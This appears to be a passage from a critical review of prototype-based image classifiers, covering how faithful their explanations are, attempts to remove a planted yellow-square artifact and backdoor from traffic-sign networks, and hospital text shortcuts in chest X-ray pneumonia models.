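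Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much prototype transformers rely on this exchange. They removed the rest of the image and separately processed each region that a network used in its explanation. On birds, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 42.6 percent for a transformer version of ProtoPNet, and from 82.5 to 0.7 percent for a later design called ProtoViT. Part of the drop comes from running the networks in a way they were never trained for. Retraining the final layers on isolated regions recovered less than half of the loss, raising accuracy to 54.3 and 15.4 percent.

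Their own network, IsoPartFormer, processes up to six parts of the object separately, as well as pairs of parts. Each class score is the exact sum of their contributions. The largest version reached 91.9 percent on birds, compared with 92.6 percent when they let all the patches exchange information.

They then removed parts from the images and compared the effect on the prediction with the contribution the network had assigned to each part. The rank correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.17 for the ProtoPNet transformer and 0.34 for the best rival. This is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than anyone has produced for PRP maps, but it applies only to whole parts. For example, the explanation gives a wing's exact share of the score but doesn't show which pixels of the wing mattered.

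However, more faithful explanations did not clearly help people. In a pilot study with 33 participants, people picked the right species from four options 43.4 percent of the time with IsoPartFormer's explanations and 40.4 percent of the time with Grad-CAM, an older heatmap method.

In *Beyond L2* (2026), Soria, Grastien and colleagues, including Xu-Darme, use proof instead of pictures. They look for a list of prototype scores that guarantees the predicted class, adding prototypes from the highest score down. At each step, they assume that the unlisted scores are as unfavorable to the prediction as possible, given only that none can exceed the lowest score on the list.

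Suppose class A has two prototypes that score 6 and 5, class B has two that score 4 and 3, and each class total is the sum of its own scores. If the list contains only the 6, A has at least 6 points, but B's prototypes could score up to 6 each, for a total of 12. Once the 5 is on the list, A has 11 points and B can have at most 10, so those two scores prove that the network will choose A.

Real lists are much longer. For ProtoPNet on birds, Soria and colleagues needed 314 prototypes on average, compared with the ten that ProtoPNet would normally display. PIPNet needed only 18. The lists are long partly because the proof must rule out combinations of scores that may never occur in a real photograph. A more detailed version, which lists pairs of cells and prototypes, needed 1,349 pairs for ProtoPNet and took about 41 minutes per image on average.

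These proofs concern the network's internal grid, not the photograph. They establish which matches are enough to decide the class, but people still need a map such as PRP's to see what each match refers to.

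## Finding and removing spurious features

Gautam and colleagues tried to remove a spurious feature from a prototype network by deleting prototypes, but this didn't work in their test on traffic signs. Deletion had seemed like an easy fix because if a network uses a watermark or a sticker, at least one prototype should match it. Gautam and colleagues then used PRP maps to find the contaminated images in the training data.

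### Deleting the suspect prototypes

The photographs come from the LISA traffic-sign collection. Gautam and colleagues sorted its 47 kinds of sign into five classes: stop, speed limit, yield, warning and restriction. They made three versions of the training data, with the yellow square on 100, 50 or 20 percent of the stop signs. For a fourth, backdoor version, they put the square on 15 percent of the stop signs and relabelled those images as speed limit signs.

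They tested each network on stop signs twice, once with the square on every sign and once with no squares. Then they deleted the prototypes whose heatmaps seemed to mark the square and retrained the last layer, which changes only the weights of the remaining prototypes. The table gives the percentage of stop signs each network classified correctly.

| Training data | Network | Marked signs | Clean signs |
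|---|---|---|---|
| Square on all stop signs | Complete | 100% | 6.5% |
| | Prototypes 6 and 8 deleted | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| | Last layer retrained | 88.8% | 38.2% |
| Square on half | Complete | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Prototypes 4 and 9 deleted | 100% | 93.0% |
| | Last layer retrained | 100% | 94.5% |
| Square on 20 percent | Complete | 99.7% | 95.8% |
| Backdoor | Complete | 1.0% | 96.0% |
| | Prototype 4 deleted | 6.5% | 96.0% |
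| | Last layer retrained | 2.5% | 95.6% |

The network trained with the square on every stop sign had hardly learned to recognize a stop sign without one. Deleting two prototypes seemed to end its reliance on the square, but retraining the last layer brought accuracy on signs with the square back to 88.8 percent. Accuracy on the same images without it was about 50 points lower, which shows that the eight remaining prototypes still responded to the square.

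Gautam and colleagues blame the heatmaps for hiding this, which is only partly fair. They also deleted the stop-sign prototypes one at a time and in pairs, and accuracy on marked signs fell only when the deleted prototypes included 6 or 8. So the heatmaps had identified the two most influential prototypes. The deletion failed because the other prototypes could replace them once they had more weight.

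The retraining also used the same contaminated images, in which the square identifies a stop sign perfectly. Earlier work had established that last-layer retraining fails when every training image fits the false pattern. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), which studies classifiers that rely on the background of bird pictures, therefore leaves this method out of its hardest comparison.

Deleting two stop-sign prototypes raised accuracy on clean stop signs from 6.5 to 38.2 percent, which is hard to explain. Similarity scores are never negative, so a stop-sign prototype that counts toward its own class and against the others can only help the network recognize stop signs. At least one of the two must have had an unexpected weight in the last layer, perhaps one that favored another class.

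### Is the square in every prototype?

For the network trained with the square on half the stop signs, the PRP maps of all ten stop-sign prototypes mark the square, seven of them strongly. The heatmaps had shown the square for only two. Gautam and colleagues concluded that the artifact is entangled with the whole network, so deleting prototypes can't remove it.

But this network still recognized 94.6 percent of clean stop signs, so relevance on the square doesn't prove that the network depends on it. The square may well contribute to a prototype's score on a marked sign, but the letters or the corners, which the PRP maps also mark, may be enough to give the same prototype a high score on a clean sign.

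The perfect score on marked signs after the deletion of prototypes 4 and 9 does not show that the network has stopped relying on the square, because a network that recognizes clean stop signs would probably recognize most marked ones too. A more informative test would be to paste the square onto yield signs and count how many the network classifies as stop signs.

The backdoor experiment comes close to that test, because the square makes the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. In the heatmaps, only one speed-limit prototype appeared to have learned the square, but the PRP maps highlighted it for almost all ten. Deleting that one prototype barely helped, which supports the PRP maps. However, Gautam and colleagues report only how many stop signs with the square the altered network classified correctly, so it is unclear whether it still classified the others as speed-limit signs.

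Schlinge and colleagues also found that a single ProtoPNet prototype often encodes several concepts. This fits the idea that the square is encoded together with letters and corners, though their evidence also comes from PRP maps.

### Faster editing, same contaminated data

Researchers still delete prototypes. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) made this much faster with a tool called Proto-RSet. Chaofan Chen and Cynthia Rudin, two of ProtoPNet's developers, co-wrote the paper.

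A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform almost equally well. Proto-RSet keeps the backbone and the prototypes fixed and describes all the last layers whose error on the training data stays below a chosen limit:

(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ 2(θ − ℓ*)

Here w is a list of last-layer weights, w* is the best list, ℓ* is its error, and θ is the limit. The matrix H describes how quickly the error grows as the weights move away from w*. The lists that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid. Deleting a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which leaves a slice of the ellipsoid, and any point in that slice gives a usable network. If the slice is empty, the tool warns that the prototype can't be removed.

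To test the tool, Donnelly and colleagues added colored squares at random positions to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species, with a different color for each species. They recruited people online to delete the prototypes that focused on the squares. The 31 participants who passed a quality check deleted an average of about 81 of the 1,509 prototypes. The computation took 2.1 minutes on average, compared with 93.7 minutes for ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that retrains the network with a penalty on unwanted prototypes.

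However, average accuracy on the validation photographs fell by 0.5 percentage points, about the same as with ordinary deletion and retraining (0.6 points). These photographs had no squares, so accuracy should have risen if the network had switched from squares to birds. Perhaps the fixed backbone had not learned enough about the birds for any change of weights to help. The study shows that people can delete prototypes quickly, but not that the network then relies less on the squares.

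Proto-RSet's guarantee also applies to the training data. If the square appears on every stop sign in that data, the networks with the lowest error will tend to use it.

The warning has a similar limitation. Donnelly and colleagues removed nine of the 21 prototypes in a skin cancer classifier, and test accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 percent. The tool warned them against removing a tenth, although that prototype did not seem to focus on the skin lesion. When they removed it anyway, accuracy dropped to 57.9 percent. The drop shows that the network relied on the prototype, but it could have done so because of an artifact that the training and test images share.

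### Sorting the training images

Gautam and colleagues proposed cleaning the data instead. Each training image has ten PRP maps, one for each prototype of its class, and they treat these as ten views of the same image. They shrink the maps to 80×80 pixels and use them to cluster the images into two groups. A person then inspects the groups, discards the one with the artifact, and retrains ProtoPNet on the rest.

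They compared three clustering methods:

- **SpRAy**, by Lapuschkin and colleagues, normally uses one LRP map per image. It links images with similar maps and looks for groups with few links between them, a technique called spectral clustering. Gautam and colleagues also ran it on the ten PRP maps joined end to end.
- **Co-Reg**, published in 2011, applies spectral clustering to several views and pushes the views toward agreement.
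- **CoMVC** trains a neural network to encode each view, combines the results with learned weights, and encourages different views of the same image to have similar codes. Kampffmeyer and Jenssen had published it with two colleagues in 2021.

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied SpRAy to brain scans. It chose groups by the gaps between the eigenvalues from the clustering, where a large gap indicates well-separated groups.

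Gautam and colleagues report the accuracy of the grouping and its F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of the artifact group that really has the square, with recall, the share of marked images that end up in that group:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score can look respectable even when a method barely separates the two groups. When half the stop signs had the square, SpRAy reached an F1 of 0.68 with an accuracy of about 54 percent. In the preprint, Gautam and colleagues give the counts for a run with the same F1, based on the maps of a single prototype. SpRAy put all 696 marked images in the artifact group, along with 643 of the 696 clean ones. The F1 of 0.68 comes from perfect recall and a precision of 0.52. Putting every image in the artifact group would have given an F1 of 0.67.

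### Different results in the preprint and the journal

The journal article repeats the experiment with new figures for SpRAy and CoMVC. It adds standard deviations, shown here for accuracy.

| Data | Method | Preprint accuracy | Preprint F1 | Journal accuracy | Journal F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on 50% | SpRAy, LRP maps | 64.66% | 0.45 | 54.06 ± 1.62% | 0.68 |
| | SpRAy, PRP maps | 53.59% | 0.68 | 53.52 ± 0.75% | 0.68 |
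| | CoMVC | 100% | 1.00 | 99.99 ± 0.00% | 0.99 |
| | Co-Reg | 99.57% | 0.99 | 99.57 ± 0.00% | 0.99 |
| Square on 20% | SpRAy, LRP maps | 72.91% | 0.04 | 75.92 ± 1.11% | 0.08 |
| | SpRAy, PRP maps | 76.29% | 0.08 | 81.98 ± 1.55% | 0.28 |
| | CoMVC | 97.27% | 0.92 | 82.27 ± 20.52% | 0.75 |
| | Co-Reg | 94.54% | 0.86 | 94.54 ± 0.00% | 0.86 |
| Backdoor | SpRAy, LRP maps | 97.61% | 0.91 | 83.18 ± 5.76% | 0.21 |
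| | SpRAy, PRP maps | 80.23% | 0.02 | 85.72 ± 3.87% | 0.30 |
| | CoMVC | 78.57% | 0.57 | 66.85 ± 6.91% | 0.76 |
| | Co-Reg | 99.42% | 0.98 | 99.42 ± 0.00% | 0.98 |

Only Co-Reg is stable and works on all three versions of the data. CoMVC is nearly perfect when the two groups are the same size, but when the square is on 20 percent of the signs, its accuracy varies greatly from run to run. Its average there is 82.27 percent, hardly better than the 80 percent achieved by labeling every image clean.

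SpRAy's result on the backdoor data changed even more. In the preprint, SpRAy with ordinary LRP maps had an F1 of 0.91, nearly matching Co-Reg, which weakened the case for using ten views. The journal's table lists an F1 of 0.21, but its text still reports 0.91 and explains why SpRAy did so well. The text also names SiMVC, a simpler relative of CoMVC, as the best method on the 20 percent data, although the new table omits SiMVC.

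One pair of figures in the journal's table doesn't add up. Co-Reg's backdoor results imply that about 14 percent of the images had the square. CoMVC put 33.15 percent of the images in the wrong group, so even if it had found every marked image, its F1 could have been at most

2 × 0.14 / (2 × 0.14 + 0.3315) ≈ 0.46

The table gives an F1 of 0.76. That would be about right for the clean group, so Gautam and colleagues may have calculated it for the wrong group.

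The comparison also leaves PRP's own contribution unclear. SpRAy and Co-Reg received the same ten PRP maps, but on the half-marked data SpRAy failed almost completely and Co-Reg succeeded almost completely, so the difference must come from how they combine the maps. Gautam and colleagues did not try Co-Reg on the upsampled heatmaps or on the original photographs, where a bright yellow square might be easy to find without any explanation method.

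### From sorted images to a better network

Neither version of the paper reports the accuracy of a network retrained on the cleaned data, so the most important test of the cleaning method is missing.

Co-Reg's figures imply that it missed about one marked image in six when 20 percent of the stop signs had the square. About 4 percent of the stop signs left after cleaning would therefore still have it. Cleaning also could not improve accuracy on clean signs by much, because the original network already recognized 95.8 percent of them. It could help more with the backdoor data, since Co-Reg found nearly all the images with false labels.

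The method cannot help the network that depended most on the square. Every stop sign in that network's training data was marked, so discarding the marked images would leave no stop signs to train on.

Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to inspect the groups, and that they haven't tested classes with several artifacts. They also call for tests on other datasets, artifacts and prototype networks. They write that a network would ideally learn from contaminated images without learning the artifact, so nobody would have to discard data.

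*Class Artifact Compensation*, a family of methods older than PRP, tries to keep the images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the method finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the artifact, then projects every image onto a plane at right angles to that direction so that the classifier can no longer detect the artifact. One variant needs fine-tuning afterwards. The method could be combined with PRP, because someone must first identify images with the artifact, and clustering could find them.

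In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) addressed the problem that one class can contain several patterns. They measured how much each internal neuron contributed to a prediction and grouped the images by these contributions instead of by pixel maps. Each group represents a typical way the network recognizes the class. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found groups for cats in cartons, dogs with tennis balls and lynxes behind fences. A person must still decide which of these patterns are a problem.

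More recent methods change the prototypes. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) detects unfamiliar inputs using a different kind of prototype, the average of a class's training images in the network's internal representation. It groups the training images that these averages misclassify and gives each group its own prototype, assuming that the images share a spurious feature with the wrong class. This requires some training images in which the spurious feature and the class don't occur together, and there are none when every stop sign is marked.

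In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026), each prototype stands for a set of named concepts, and a person can correct the network by changing the prototype it assigned to part of an image. One correction can fix several related concepts at once, and on the bird photographs such corrections improved accuracy much more than rival methods. But they fix mistakes in individual predictions, and fixing the stop-sign network requires a lasting change.

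### Hospital marks on chest X-rays

The yellow square is an artificial example. *Demonstrating The Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-ray Image-based Diagnostics* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2022) applies PRP to a problem that can arise whenever researchers combine medical images from different hospitals. If most of the pneumonia cases come from one hospital, a network can score well by recognizing the hospital.

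They mixed two public collections, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, and trained 11 ProtoPNets to detect pneumonia. Each network was trained on 1,099 images with pneumonia and 1,099 without. Across the 11 networks, the share of pneumonia images from ChestX-ray14 rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, while the share of pneumonia-free images from ChestX-ray14 fell by the same amount.

The networks at the two extremes were almost always right when the test images followed the same pattern as the training data, and almost always wrong when the pattern was reversed. On an evenly mixed test set, they did no better than chance. The network trained on an even mixture did best on that set, at 63.89 percent, and training on even a 60–40 split lowered the result considerably. On the easier task of telling abnormal X-rays from normal ones, the best result was 73.01 percent.

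With unbalanced data, the PRP maps highlight text printed on the X-rays, which suggests that the networks were using it. This text can include the orientation, the time and details of the hospital. With an even mixture, the maps mainly highlight the center of the image.

Balancing the hospitals did not remove every artifact, because some are correlated with a disease rather than a hospital. One prototype for the absence of pneumonia marked chest tubes, which are common in patients with a collapsed lung. A network that uses this prototype could predict pneumonia because a tube is missing.

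Gautam and colleagues also checked the maps' faithfulness by replacing the lowest-ranked half of the pixels with random values. If a map ranks the pixels correctly, the similarity scores should fall only a little. PRP did slightly better than upsampling on two of the three networks they tested and slightly worse on the third. For the network trained on an even mixture, the scores fell by an average of 48 percent with PRP and 53 percent with upsampling. So even PRP's lower-ranked half contained pixels that mattered, unless the random values themselves disturbed the match.

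The reversal in accuracy is strong evidence, independent of the maps, that the networks recognized which hospital an image came from. But images from two hospitals can also differ in contrast or processing, and only the maps indicate that the networks used the text. Covering the text and testing the networks again would show how much of the effect the text caused.
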